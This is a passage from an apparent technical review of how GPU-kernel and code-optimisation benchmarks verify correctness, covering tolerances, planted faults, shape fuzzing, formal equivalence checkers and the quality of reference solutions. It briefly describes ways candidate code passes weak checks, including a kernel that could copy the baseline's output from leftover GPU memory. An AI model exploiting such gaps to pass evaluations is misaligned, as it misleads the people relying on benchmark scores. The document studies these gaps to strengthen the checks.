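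Some alterations don't compile or make no difference, so the team counted a fault only if they found a valid input that exposed it. That left 7,384 faults. The official check, with its five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9%. The share varied greatly between types of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | subtracts instead of adding | 8.7% |
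| Indexing | reads along the wrong axis | 14.4% |
| Semantic | breaks ties differently | 14.9% |
| Boundary | skips the end of the data | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | doesn't wait for other threads | 27.8% |
| Precision | keeps a running total in fp16 | 78.6% |

Kernels with boundary faults pass because of the sizes of the test inputs. If a kernel processes a row in blocks of 256 elements, a row of 1,000 fills three blocks and leaves 232 elements for a fourth, which needs special handling. Tests that use only row lengths divisible by 256 can't reveal a fault in that handling. Synchronisation faults let one thread read a value before another has written it, which may produce a wrong result only on some runs. Most precision faults cause errors within the tolerance. Of the 183 faulty kernels that rounded results to fp16 before storing them, 169 passed.

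The check does slightly worse on complete neural networks, where it missed at least 17.3% of the faults. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90% of the altered versions passed, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which has normalisation layers that keep rescaling the values. Some of the alterations counted in these two figures may be harmless.

These percentages are not error rates for AI-written kernels. The 78.6%, for example, matters less if models seldom make precision errors. In a small test of whether the faults were realistic, Du and colleagues asked a language model for 60 optimised kernels without telling it about the fault types. Three were wrong. One did not compile, and the other two had faults of types listed in the table.

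### Which inputs must a kernel handle?

Auditors who test with new inputs have to decide which ones the task permits, and researchers disagree about this for GPU kernels. Each KernelBench task includes a function that generates its inputs. Ouyang and colleagues say this function specifies the exact tensors (arrays of numbers) the kernel needs to handle.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, nevertheless treat the fixed shapes as a flaw, and also criticise KernelBench for never varying a tensor's memory layout. To estimate the effect, they took three AI-written kernels for each single-operation task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on kernels from Sakana AI's system, the AI CUDA Engineer. KernelBench's check had overstated the share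 of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

*KernelBench-Verified* keeps the shapes fixed, on the grounds that knowing them is a legitimate source of speed. One kernel written by GPT-5.5 loops over exactly 64 channels, the number in its task. Because this number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can unroll the loop and keep the intermediate values in fast registers, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With 128 channels, it would ignore half the data. The kernel is correct for the task as Ouyang and colleagues define it, but a library that accepted any number of channels could not use it safely.

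The stricter benchmark instead varies the input values, testing each candidate on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Negation caught the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. Rescaling exposed numerical weaknesses. For example, one kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This needs only one pass over the data, but it can lose most of the significant digits when the two numbers are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 when they were multiplied by 3.

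Some errors go undetected on all four sets of inputs. One task calculates the average loss from a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions and a list of 32,768 targets. A kernel by Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to the rows of the table instead of the columns. This hardly changes the average on random data, so the kernel passed, with a speedup of 8.3×.

Du and colleagues found that the stricter protocol detected 8.5 percentage points more of their planted faults than the original check did. The new inputs accounted for 4.0 points, and tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 accounted for 4.5. Rescaling the inputs cannot expose faults in partial blocks, however many scaling factors the benchmark adds, because the inputs keep the same shape.

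Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, varied the shapes, mixing regular sizes such as 256 with irregular ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. The new check passed all 15 correct kernels and caught all 9 that contained planted faults of kinds that language models are known to make.

One of the planted faults shows why the awkward sizes matter. A softmax kernel should fill the unused places in its last block with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. The faulty version used 0, whose exponential is 1, so each unused place added 1 to the sum by which the kernel divides. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the correct outputs are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel gives 1/4. It failed 6 of 10 tests with awkward sizes and none of 10 with regular ones.

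Nine planted faults can show that a type of error escapes the usual check, but not how common that error is in practice. Fifteen correct kernels are also too few to rule out false alarms. Even if they were a random sample, a check that wrongly rejected 18% of correct kernels would have about a 5% chance of passing all 15.

A similar disagreement concerns inputs that contain infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0). CUDA's fmaxf function returns the larger of two numbers and ignores NaN, so a ReLU kernel that uses it turns NaN into 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, count this as a fault. They argue that a kernel advertised as a drop-in replacement must reproduce the original's behaviour, and that hiding a NaN turns a visible training failure into silently corrupted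 data. They acknowledge, however, that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs.

The decision has a large effect on their results. They applied ten checks to 2,638 kernels from a public training set. The system that produced the kernels had recorded a speed relative to PyTorch for each one. At least one check failed for 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% failed in a way that involves no tolerance. Of the 1,043 kernels that failed in this way, 868 mishandled NaN or infinity. Without the check for NaN and infinity, the share with any failure falls to 42.9%, and the share with a failure that involves no tolerance falls to 8.7%.

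Shah and Shrestha's verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's original check accepted, and accepted 14 that the original check rejected. Their verifier is therefore stricter, but these counts don't show whether its extra rejections are right. Better evidence comes from 31 disputed kernels that Shah and Shrestha examined by hand before applying their final filters. They judged 16 to be plainly broken and 8 to have real errors whose importance depends on the tolerance. The other 7 fell outside the scope of the audit.

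### What the headline failure rates count

In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report the highest failure rates, but most of the failures have little to do with wrong numbers. They audited six checkers from published benchmarks and kernel-writing systems, using 716 candidates. For each candidate, they asked whether its outputs were correct, whether it did the main computation itself, and whether the timing covered all the work. Of the candidates that a checker had accepted and the audit could decide, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed, depending on the checker.

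A candidate can get the right answer by calling the vendor's library instead of computing it with its own kernel, and comparing outputs can't detect this at any tolerance. Li and colleagues replaced the results of suspected library calls with random noise and checked whether the candidate's final output changed. In the two main collections, they found forbidden library use in 52% to 68% of the accepted candidates, and wrong outputs in only 4% to 10%.

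"Forbidden" here means forbidden by the audit's own rule. Not all of the original prompts for these collections banned library calls for the main computation. When human reviewers judged a sample of 120 candidates under a rule that allowed openly declared library use, their estimates for the main collections were 44% to 52%, compared with the audit's 56% to 71%. One disputed kernel spent 99.6% of its GPU time in library code. The audit failed it, but the reviewers passed it because it was described as leaving the matrix multiplications unchanged.

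Three of the audits included kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer, which makes it easier to see how much the definition matters:

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | wrong output on the added tests | correctness overstated by 31 points |
| Shah and Shrestha | any failed check except those on precision | 43 of 213 kernels (20%) |
| Li and colleagues | wrong output | 35 of 229 kernels (15%) |
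| Li and colleagues | forbidden library use | 93 of 229 kernels (41%) |

The samples differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Of the 43 failures Shah and Shrestha found, 37 involved a change of shape. When they kept the original shape and varied only the input values, just one kernel in their sample gave wrong values.

The best-known result from *KernelBench-Verified* is that GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard protocol to 0.88 under the stricter one, but most of the fall comes from a faster baseline. The stricter protocol switches on TF32, a PyTorch setting that speeds up fp32 matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA GPUs by using fewer digits. On short sequences of operations, this change alone cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new correctness tests only lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts such as the ReLU kernel are easier,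 the new tests cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 lowered it to 0.90.

### When a check rejects correct kernels

If the tolerance is too tight, correct code fails the check. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the single-operation tasks at a tolerance of 0.001 but 83% at 0.0001, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 95% to 71%. The paper attributes the losses mainly to kernels that add up many numbers in a valid but different order, because their expected rounding error can exceed 0.0001.

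The stricter tolerance also raised GPT-5.5's average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25, although the kernels themselves were unchanged. The average covers only tasks that the model solved, and the kernels that failed the stricter check were mostly slow.

Extreme inputs, like a tight tolerance, can make a correct kernel fail. When a sum contains large positive and negative terms, they may cancel and leave a result near zero. The relative allowance shrinks with the result, but the rounding error still depends on the size of the terms. When Du and colleagues multiplied the inputs to a sum of 4,096 mixed-sign terms by 300, a correct kernel exceeded the tolerance of 0.01. Much larger inputs didn't cause a failure when they all had the same sign, because the allowance grew with the result.

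They also reconstructed a fuzzer from Sarkar's description, with input sizes spanning six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own program, which may differ from the reconstruction, rejected none of its 15 correct kernels. The reconstruction still shows that a fuzzer can reject correct code when nobody tests its inputs on correct code first.

Mistakes in the harness can make a correct kernel look wrong. Some tasks create a layer with random weights, so the baseline and the candidate must start from the same random seed. When Agarwal and colleagues forgot to reset the seed, three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. In another case, they divided each error by the size of the correct value, with a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹². Some correct values were almost zero, so three correct convolutions seemed to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

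Existing checkers regularly reject candidates they should accept. Six checkers each rejected between 9 and 21 (5.2% to 12.2%) of the 172 candidates that passed Li and colleagues' audit.

The check cannot meaningfully test correctness for two of KernelBench's 50 complete networks. Du and colleagues ran PyTorch's version of each in fp32 and again in fp64, a 64-bit format with about 16 decimal digits of precision. The two outputs differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance, and by as much as 0.74 in one task. A candidate could therefore be more accurate than the fp32 baseline and still fail.

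### Better checks

A higher-precision run of the baseline can also be used to set the tolerance. Li and colleagues run it in both fp32 and fp64 and treat the gap between the two outputs as normal rounding error. For fp32 outputs, they set

- atol to 4 times the 99th percentile of the absolute gaps, or 10⁻⁸ if that is larger
- rtol to 4 times the 99th percentile of the relative gaps, or 10⁻⁵ if that is larger

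In the softmax task, this would give an allowance of about 10⁻⁸, or about 1/200 of a typical correct value, so an output of zeros would fail. If the calculated relative tolerance is above 0.001, they leave the comparison undecided, because passing a looser test would prove little.

Shah and Shrestha derive the tolerance for reordered sums from a formula that needs no earlier runs of correct kernels. The tolerance is about 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where N is the number of terms and ε is the format's relative rounding step (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for fp32). For a million fp32 terms, it is roughly 0.05% of that scale.

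Agarwal and colleagues measure error relative to the whole output. They require the root-mean-square error to be below 2% of the root-mean-square output, and the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest correct value. An output of all zeros has an error of 100% on both measures. The second measure catches local faults that an average can hide. If a softmax kernel left one of 4,096 similar rows blank, the first measure would be √(1/4,096), or about 1.6%, so the kernel would pass the first test but fail the second. Some operations allow an even simpler test, such as checking that each softmax row adds up to 1.

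Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of planted faults with two chosen inputs per task, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random inputs. Usually, one of the two was an ordinary random input and the other was aimed at a particular weakness. When they chose the inputs using half the faults and tested them on the other half, they detected 94.8%. They discarded any input on which a known correct kernel failed, to avoid false alarms caused by extreme values.

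The harness should also call each kernel more than once. One candidate in Li and colleagues' audit gave the right answer on its first call and wrong ones on its second and third. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix-multiplication kernel with a recorded speedup of 4.04 that returned the same block of memory every time, so each new call overwrote the previous result. They also require five repeated runs to give byte-identical outputs, and 4.9% of the kernels they could test this way failed. This test is stricter than an accuracy check, because a kernel whose threads add their results in whatever order they finish can vary in the last digit and still be accurate enough. Benchmark designers therefore have to specify whether repeated runs must give identical results.

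None of these tests help if the candidate can copy the correct output. Zhu and colleagues point out that KernelBench runs the PyTorch version first, in the same process as the candidate. The correct output may still be in GPU memory, where a kernel that reads past the end of its own array could find it and pass on any input, at any tolerance. Running the candidate in a separate process, with no access to the PyTorch version's output, prevents this.

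Stronger checks sometimes rule out fast code that would otherwise have scored well on a benchmark. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that writes kernels for SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark. One of its kernels was correct on every official shape and 1.62 times as fast as the baseline, but on deliberately extreme inputs its values exceeded the largest number fp16 can hold. The team replaced it with a kernel that handled those inputs but ran at about 0.48 times the baseline's speed.

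## Can equivalence be proved instead of tested?

Tools can prove equivalence for many pairs of programs, covering all permitted inputs, although no procedure can decide it for every pair. Compiler engineers do this with translation validation, which checks a piece of code against its optimised version rather than proving that the optimiser is always right. The check doesn't depend on how the new version was produced, so it also works on a language model's rewrite.

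### Turning two programs into one question

The validator translates both programs into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for an input on which their results differ. This is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. If it finds such an input, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running both programs. If it shows that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent, provided the formulas describe them accurately. The solver may also run out of time or memory before it reaches either result.

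Suppose the baseline multiplies an unsigned 32-bit integer x by 2, and the candidate shifts x left by one bit. The solver receives this question:

is there an x for which (x × 2) mod 2³² ≠ x << 1?

Doubling a binary number moves every bit one place left. The top bit would then stand for 2³², which the mod removes, and a 0 fills the lowest place. The shift does the same to every bit, so doubling and shifting give the same result for all 4.3 billion values of x.

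If a candidate simplifies (x × 2) / 2 to x, the solver can return x = 2,147,483,648 as a counterexample. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, doubling this number wraps around to 0, so the original expression returns 0 instead of x.

With signed integers, a C compiler may make the same simplification and replace (x × 2) / 2 with x. The two versions differ only where the original overflows, and signed overflow is undefined behaviour, which means the language places no requirement on what the program does. The compiler may not make the reverse change, because that would introduce an overflow into code that had none.

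Validators therefore check a one-way relation called refinement. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. For any input where the original returns a well-defined value, the new version must return the same value without triggering undefined behaviour. If the original triggers undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, the new version may do anything.

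### Where solvers get stuck

Alive2, the leading validator for LLVM, turns each 32-bit number into 32 true-or-false variables and each operation into a circuit that connects them. These circuits are small for shifts and additions but large for multiplication and division. For unsigned integers, (x / y) × y never exceeds x, because the division rounds down. Liao and colleagues used Alive2 to try to prove this for 32-bit numbers, and it had not produced a result after two hours.

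Loops are harder still because the number of iterations can depend on the input. Alive2 copies the loop body a fixed number of times and checks only the runs that finish within that limit. With 16 copies, it covers the loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to N only up to about N = 16. The formula N(N+1)/2 would pass because it first overflows at N = 46,341, far beyond that limit. A proof by induction covers any number of iterations, but someone has to find a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every iteration.

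Whether two programs are equivalent can depend on which inputs the task permits, such as arrays that overlap in memory. For example, a loop might set a[i] = b[i] + 1, while a faster version handles eight elements at a time. If b[1] and a[0] are the same location, each step of the original after the first reads what the previous step wrote, but the faster version reads eight old values at once. Alive2 reports this as a counterexample unless the user rules out overlapping arrays.

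Calls to external functions are a problem because the solver may have no description of what they compute. It can treat such a function as an unknown that always returns the same result for the same argument. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) did this for the exponential function. Its system accepted kernels that applied `expf` to the same argument as the reference, but rejected one that called `__expf`, a faster approximation. The method doesn't work for calls that write files or change hidden state.

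### Vectorised loops and assembly code

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) applied Alive2 to code written by GPT-4. The model had to vectorise 149 loops over integer arrays, which means rewriting each loop to process several array elements with one instruction. GPT-4 made up to 100 attempts at each loop, and for 125 loops at least one attempt matched the original on random inputs.

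Alive2 proved 57 of these 125 candidates correct, refuted 37 and left 31 undecided. So nearly 30% of the candidates that had passed the tests were wrong under Alive2's rules. One of the refuted vectorised loops always read an array that the original loop read only when a condition failed. That can be undefined behaviour if the array isn't valid to read, but an ordinary test may show no difference.

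Alive2 alone settled only 43 of the 125. The team settled another 51 by unrolling the loops in the C code beforehand and, for a few simple loops, checking each array position separately.

The 57 proofs also assume that arrays don't overlap and that the number of iterations is a multiple of the vector width, so they don't cover leftover elements. They cover only one pass through the vectorised loop, typically eight elements. A candidate that handled the first eight elements correctly and then advanced a counter by the wrong amount would pass. The random tests run the loop for longer and would probably catch this error, so the two checks complement each other.

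In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) relied on tests alone. They asked models to speed up assembly code that the GCC compiler had already optimised at its highest standard setting. Earlier tools for this task, called superoptimisers, used formal verification, which restricted them to short code without loops. The programs in *SuperCoder* average 130 lines and include loops.

Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The reward was the program's speedup if it passed every test and zero otherwise. The share of programs passing all tests rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup rose from 1.10 to 1.46. Each program has about nine tests, which together execute 96.2% of its lines on average. Even if nine test inputs were a random sample, a program that passed on all of them could still be wrong on up to 28% of inputs, at 95% confidence.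 Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the tests only approximate equivalence, and nobody knows how many of the passing programs a validator would show to be non-equivalent.

### Equivalence checkers for GPU kernels

Although GPU kernels have thousands of threads, they are in some ways easier to prove equivalent than ordinary code, because array sizes are usually fixed and the sequence of operations seldom depends on the data. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that relies on both properties. Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so that every output becomes an expression in the inputs, and then checks whether the two kernels' expressions are algebraically equal.

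For example, a simple softmax kernel calculates e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ). A faster and more stable one first subtracts the largest input M, giving e^(xᵢ−M) / Σ e^(xⱼ−M). Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e^M gives the first, so the two are equal for all inputs. During the symbolic run, Volta also checks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory location without coordination and at least one writes to it.

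Volta proved equivalence for all four model-written kernels in its evaluation: one convolution and three matrix multiplications by Claude Code. Four kernels are too few to estimate a success rate. The tool also checks only the first block of threads and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way, so it would miss a fault confined to the last block.

In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) tested their checker, DIRIGO, on a much larger sample. DIRIGO takes one position in the output and uses a solver to check whether any input makes the two programs differ there, whereas a conventional test compares every output value for a single input. A fault triggered by rare inputs often affects many output positions, so checking a few positions may be enough to find it.

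In one example, a kernel drops half of the 64 partial sums it should add. The next step is GELU, which returns almost zero for strongly negative numbers. KernelBench's random inputs make both the full sum and the half sum strongly negative, so the outputs barely differ. In 400,000 sampled output positions, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. The solver can find inputs with larger sums that make the error obvious.

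DIRIGO examined 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, all of which had passed KernelBench's tests:

- 600 (8.6%) had a bug. Of these, 226 computed wrong values and 374 broke the rules of CUDA programming, for instance through data races.
- 3,341 (47.8%) were correct at every position checked. For 1,646 of them, DIRIGO covered the whole output, which amounts to a proof.
- 1,175 (16.8%) ran out of time.
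- 1,872 (26.8%) used features that DIRIGO doesn't support.

Of the 226 kernels with wrong values, 218 failed at the first position examined. The tool counts a wrong value only after reproducing it on the real programs, so it left out 221 suspected differences. Finding bugs takes much less time than proving there are none. The median search for a bug took 1.9 seconds, while a complete check of some kernels would take an estimated seven years.

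### When the model supplies the proof

A language model can also write the proof. Many recent systems use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. An invalid proof fails the check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

Liao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write Lean proofs for 148 LLVM transformations, half of them deliberately invalid. The model proved all 74 valid ones and found checked counterexamples for 73 of the invalid ones. The division example that Alive2 failed on took 339 seconds. The system handles only integers and a narrow class of loops, with no memory operations or floating point.

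*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs of equivalence to code optimisation. The model receives a function f written in Lean and must return a faster function f′ with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. Models did this for 156 of 189 functions. Some changes were substantial, such as replacing an exponential search with dynamic programming, which stores intermediate results for reuse, but the median speedup was only 1.117×.

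Little practical software is written in Lean, so the team had a model translate 17 applications into it from C, C++, Go and Rust. Models then produced 92 proved rewrites of the translated functions, but only 15 ran faster than the corresponding function in the original language. The proofs also show only that each rewrite is equivalent to the Lean translation. Differential testing was used to check that the translation matches the original program.

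For GPU kernels, *ProofWright* (2025) reported proving equivalence for 14% of kernels on KernelBench's single-operation tasks. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) did much better on a small sample. Its system first requires a proof that the kernel has no data races. A model then divides the program into segments and proves that each one matches its part of the PyTorch computation. GLM 5.3 completed 10 of 12 proofs for single operations, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed all five for fused ones. Every failed proof ran out of attempts or budget. The system also rejected all 42 kernels into which the team had planted a fault.

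LARK completed proofs for nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used software. It rejected the tenth because one thread reads a value while another may be writing it. The kernel discards that value, so the race is harmless and no output test could find it. A benchmark that required race freedom would fail this kernel even though its results are correct.

These proofs are expensive. Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens (word fragments) for each fused kernel.

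| System | Checked | Proved | Refuted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taneja and colleagues | 125 vectorised loops that passed tests | 45.6% | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| Biberstein and colleagues | 6,988 kernels that passed tests | 23.6% | 8.6% | 67.9% |
| Driscoll and colleagues | 4 model-written kernels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 148 LLVM transformations, half invalid | 50.0% | 49.3% | 0.7% |
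| Ye, Ghai and colleagues | 189 Lean functions to speed up | 82.5% | – | 17.5% |
| *ProofWright* | KernelBench single operations | 14% | – | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 model-written kernels | 88.2% | 0% | 11.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 kernels from existing software | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A dash means the system counts only successful proofs. The rows differ too much in difficulty to be ranked. *KernelArmor* (2026), which checks memory and thread safety but not equivalence, shows how much results depend on the sample. It verified 89% of 100 older KernelBench kernels but only 11.4% of a harder set of 1,370, and flagged 78.6% of the harder set as potentially faulty.

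### Real numbers or floating-point numbers?

Volta, DIRIGO and LARK all treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so reordering a sum makes no difference. This avoids false alarms about harmless rounding, but it also hides real precision faults. For example, Volta treats a conversion from fp32 to fp16 as no change, so it would accept a kernel that adds up a long sum in fp16. KernelBench's tests also missed most planted faults of this type.

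Browne and colleagues instead reason exactly about 32-bit floating-point values. For each of 30 KernelBench problems, Claude Opus 5 produced a kernel and an equivalence proof, and 22 of the kernels also passed a separate check for memory and thread safety. GPT-5.6 Terra produced equivalence proofs for 18 problems, and 11 of those kernels also passed the safety check. The system rejected a ReLU kernel that returned −0 where PyTorch's returns +0. It also rejected a later version that was correct on every input but that the automated prover could not verify, so a failed proof does not necessarily mean that a kernel has a bug.

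Exact equality doesn't suit fast kernels, because it requires each sum to be computed in a specified order, and Driscoll and colleagues note that optimised kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit. Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast code. A kernel benchmark needs a proof that the rounding error stays within a stated bound for all permitted inputs, and none of these systems provides one.

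### Can a model judge equivalence itself?

It would be simpler to show a model both programs and ask whether they are equivalent. *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization* (Wei, 2026) describes EquiBench, a benchmark of this ability. Wei tested 19 models on program pairs from four sources: C programs with and without unused code, GPU programs with different compiler schedules, assembly code from a superoptimiser, and programming-contest entries.

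Newer models still make mistakes when judging equivalence. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages. Every model was right at least 66% of the time. The lowest score is weak, because a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

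False acceptances matter more to a benchmark. In Dristi and Dwyer's comparison of fuzzing with three model judges, the two weaker judges correctly classified only 51% and 75% of the pairs of non-equivalent programs written by different authors. Ye, Ghai and colleagues cite a system that combined a model's judgement with a bounded checker and wrongly accepted 33.8% of cases.

A model can also reach the right verdict through a wrong argument. Wang and colleagues showed Opus 5.5 two programs that draw a row of a fractal. The original resets its coordinates at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version does so at the start of the next. Opus correctly called them equivalent, but its argument assumed that both programs have the same coordinates between pixels. In a sample run, the coordinates at that point were (0, 0) in one program and (5, 0) in the other.

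When the models had to write their arguments in a form that software could check, the share of proofs accepted at the first attempt ranged from 36% to 94%. Feedback from the checker raised the overall rate from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models passed 97%. Opus's checked proof of the fractal example replaced the false assumption with three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last one.

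A model's verdict is therefore useful evidence, especially if it comes with a counterexample the harness can run. A verdict of "equivalent" gives the harness nothing to run, and its reliability depends on the model's error rate on similar code.

### Which benchmarks could require proofs now?

GPU-kernel benchmarks are the best placed to use equivalence proofs, because their tasks have fixed shapes and a PyTorch reference. A harness could reject any candidate for which a solver finds a reproducible counterexample, and record which of the others have been proved equivalent. It would still need numerical tests for rounding errors. It could not yet require a proof for every candidate, since DIRIGO completed one for fewer than a quarter of kernels.

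Whether equivalence can be proved for standalone functions depends on the language. A benchmark of Lean functions can already require a proof. Alive2 can check short integer routines in C, within the limits on loops described above. PIE's C++ contest programs and SuperCoder's assembly programs are longer and contain many loops, so a checker would probably reach no verdict on many of them. None of these systems checks ordinary Python functions.

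Any benchmark that adopts proofs needs a rule for undecided candidates, which the checker can neither prove nor disprove equivalent. On Taneja and colleagues' 149 loops, GPT-4's success rate would be 38% if undecided candidates failed and 59% if they passed. If they fail, the score partly measures the power of the checker, and the rule may encourage overly cautious rewrites. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a model trained to imitate a compiler optimisation passed Alive2's checks but applied fewer changes, and its programs took nearly twice as long to run as the compiler's.

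Repository benchmarks such as GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency can't require proofs yet. A change to pandas may involve Python objects, compiled C code, exceptions and shared state, and no existing checker models all of them together. Someone could prove that a rewrite of a small numerical routine is correct, but the harness would still have to test how the rest of the library uses that routine.

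## Where do expert reference solutions come from, and how good are they?

Once a candidate passes the checker, its score usually depends on its speed relative to the reference solution. Papers often describe this solution as expert work, but benchmark teams obtain it in very different ways, and for one benchmark an early language model wrote it.

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency take each reference solution from a commit or pull request that made a real project's library faster. The developer who wrote it usually knew the code well, and the maintainers accepted the change, so it had to be clear and general enough to keep. But most of these developers were probably fixing a particular slowdown rather than trying to reach the shortest possible running time, and they could stop once the code was fast enough.

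AlgoTune uses library functions as both its references and its baselines. Developers have worked on these functions for years, but the functions have to handle a wide range of inputs and report errors clearly, which slows them down. Code written for one narrow task can skip that work.

According to Le and colleagues, ENAMEL, EvalPerf, Mercury and EffiBench supply an ordinary solution and a faster one for each Python function. For ENAMEL and EvalPerf, people optimised functions from HumanEval and MBPP by hand. Mercury's team collected accepted submissions to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and picked out the faster ones by running time. EffiBench's ordinary solutions come from LeetCode's discussion forum, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, generated the faster ones. In all four benchmarks, the harness compares a model's code with the ordinary solution. The faster solution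 is included to show that the task leaves room for improvement.

Some teams build the references themselves. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled the 1,854 tasks in *PerfCodeBench*, which cover six languages, from public software such as the JSON parser simdjson and the compression library LZ4. They gave every task a baseline, a reference and a harness, then made variants by changing properties such as input size. They removed many near-duplicates from a pool of more than 8,000 tasks, along with tasks that had unstable timings or a reference no faster than the baseline.

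The paper calls the references human-expert solutions, but lists among its limitations that some baselines and references are "benchmark-internal constructions". A team that writes both the slow and the fast version also sets the gap in running time between them, and a naive baseline makes the speedup look large. The main score is the share of this gap that a candidate closes, capped at 1, so a candidate gets no extra credit for beating the reference. In the worked example, where the baseline takes 10 seconds, the reference 2 and the candidate 4, the candidate would score (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75.

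### How GSO finds its expert commits

Shetty and colleagues searched popular GitHub repositories in three steps:

1. A language model, helped by simple rules about code changes, picks out commits that seem to be about speed.
2. A language model writes the performance tests described earlier, and the pipeline runs them before and after the commit to confirm a speedup with unchanged outputs. One test has llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, complete prompts from a collection of chat conversations.
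3. People review what is left. They remove tasks with weak tests or results that they can't reproduce, and choose a varied set by looking at the size of the edit, the number of files and functions it touches, its languages and its speedup.

The team also let a few models attempt some early candidates. In some cases, a trivial change such as caching a function's output matched the expert's speed.

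The 102 remaining tasks are a skewed sample of optimisation work, and 70 of them come from NumPy and pandas. The search only finds commits that look like performance work, so it can miss a speedup made as part of a large refactoring. The gain also has to be big enough to measure when a test calls a public function, which excludes commits that save memory or remove small overheads across a whole program. SWE-Perf's final check is much less strict, since it accepts a gain of just over 5%.

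GSO's manual review favours complex edits, so a one-line fix with a large effect is less likely to be included. The benchmark therefore tests models on unusually difficult optimisations, and its scores are a weaker guide to how they handle everyday ones. The expert edits range from 7 to 1,477 lines, although some of those lines are only formatting, documentation or minor refactoring.

The tests also favour the expert's solution. The model that writes them is given the expert's commit, and a test counts towards qualifying that commit only if the commit makes the test run faster. If a library function has two slow parts and the expert fixed one, the tests will tend to use inputs for which the part the expert fixed matters. A candidate that fixed the other part equally well might then show little speedup.

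### Are the references faster than the code they improve on?

In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le and colleagues tested whether the reference solutions in four benchmarks of Python functions run faster than the ordinary solutions. For each of 1,538 tasks, they ran each solution 30 times on the benchmark's own tests. They then applied the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all 60 running times and checks whether one solution's times tend to be lower.

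Only 94 of the 1,538 references (6.11%) were significantly faster than the ordinary solutions. At the 5% threshold used, about 77 would have appeared significantly faster by chance even if the programs in every pair were equally fast. But in 92 of the 94 cases, the reference was faster in at least about 74% of comparisons between one of its runs and one run of the ordinary solution. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so most of the 94 gains are probably real.

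The other 1,444 references are a mixed group. The statistical test looked only for references that were faster, so this group includes any that were slower, as well as any that failed the correctness tests or timed out. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 308:

- 99 contained no meaningful improvement. Of these, 80 only rearranged or renamed things, 4 swapped in an equivalent built-in function, and 15 were identical to the ordinary solution.
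- 209 had a change that should make the code faster, usually a better algorithm, but the tests didn't reveal it.

In one Mercury task, the "faster" solution merely reorders the conditions and uses `elif`. Mercury, like EffiBench, timed each program only once, so random variation could easily have made one of two equivalent programs look faster.

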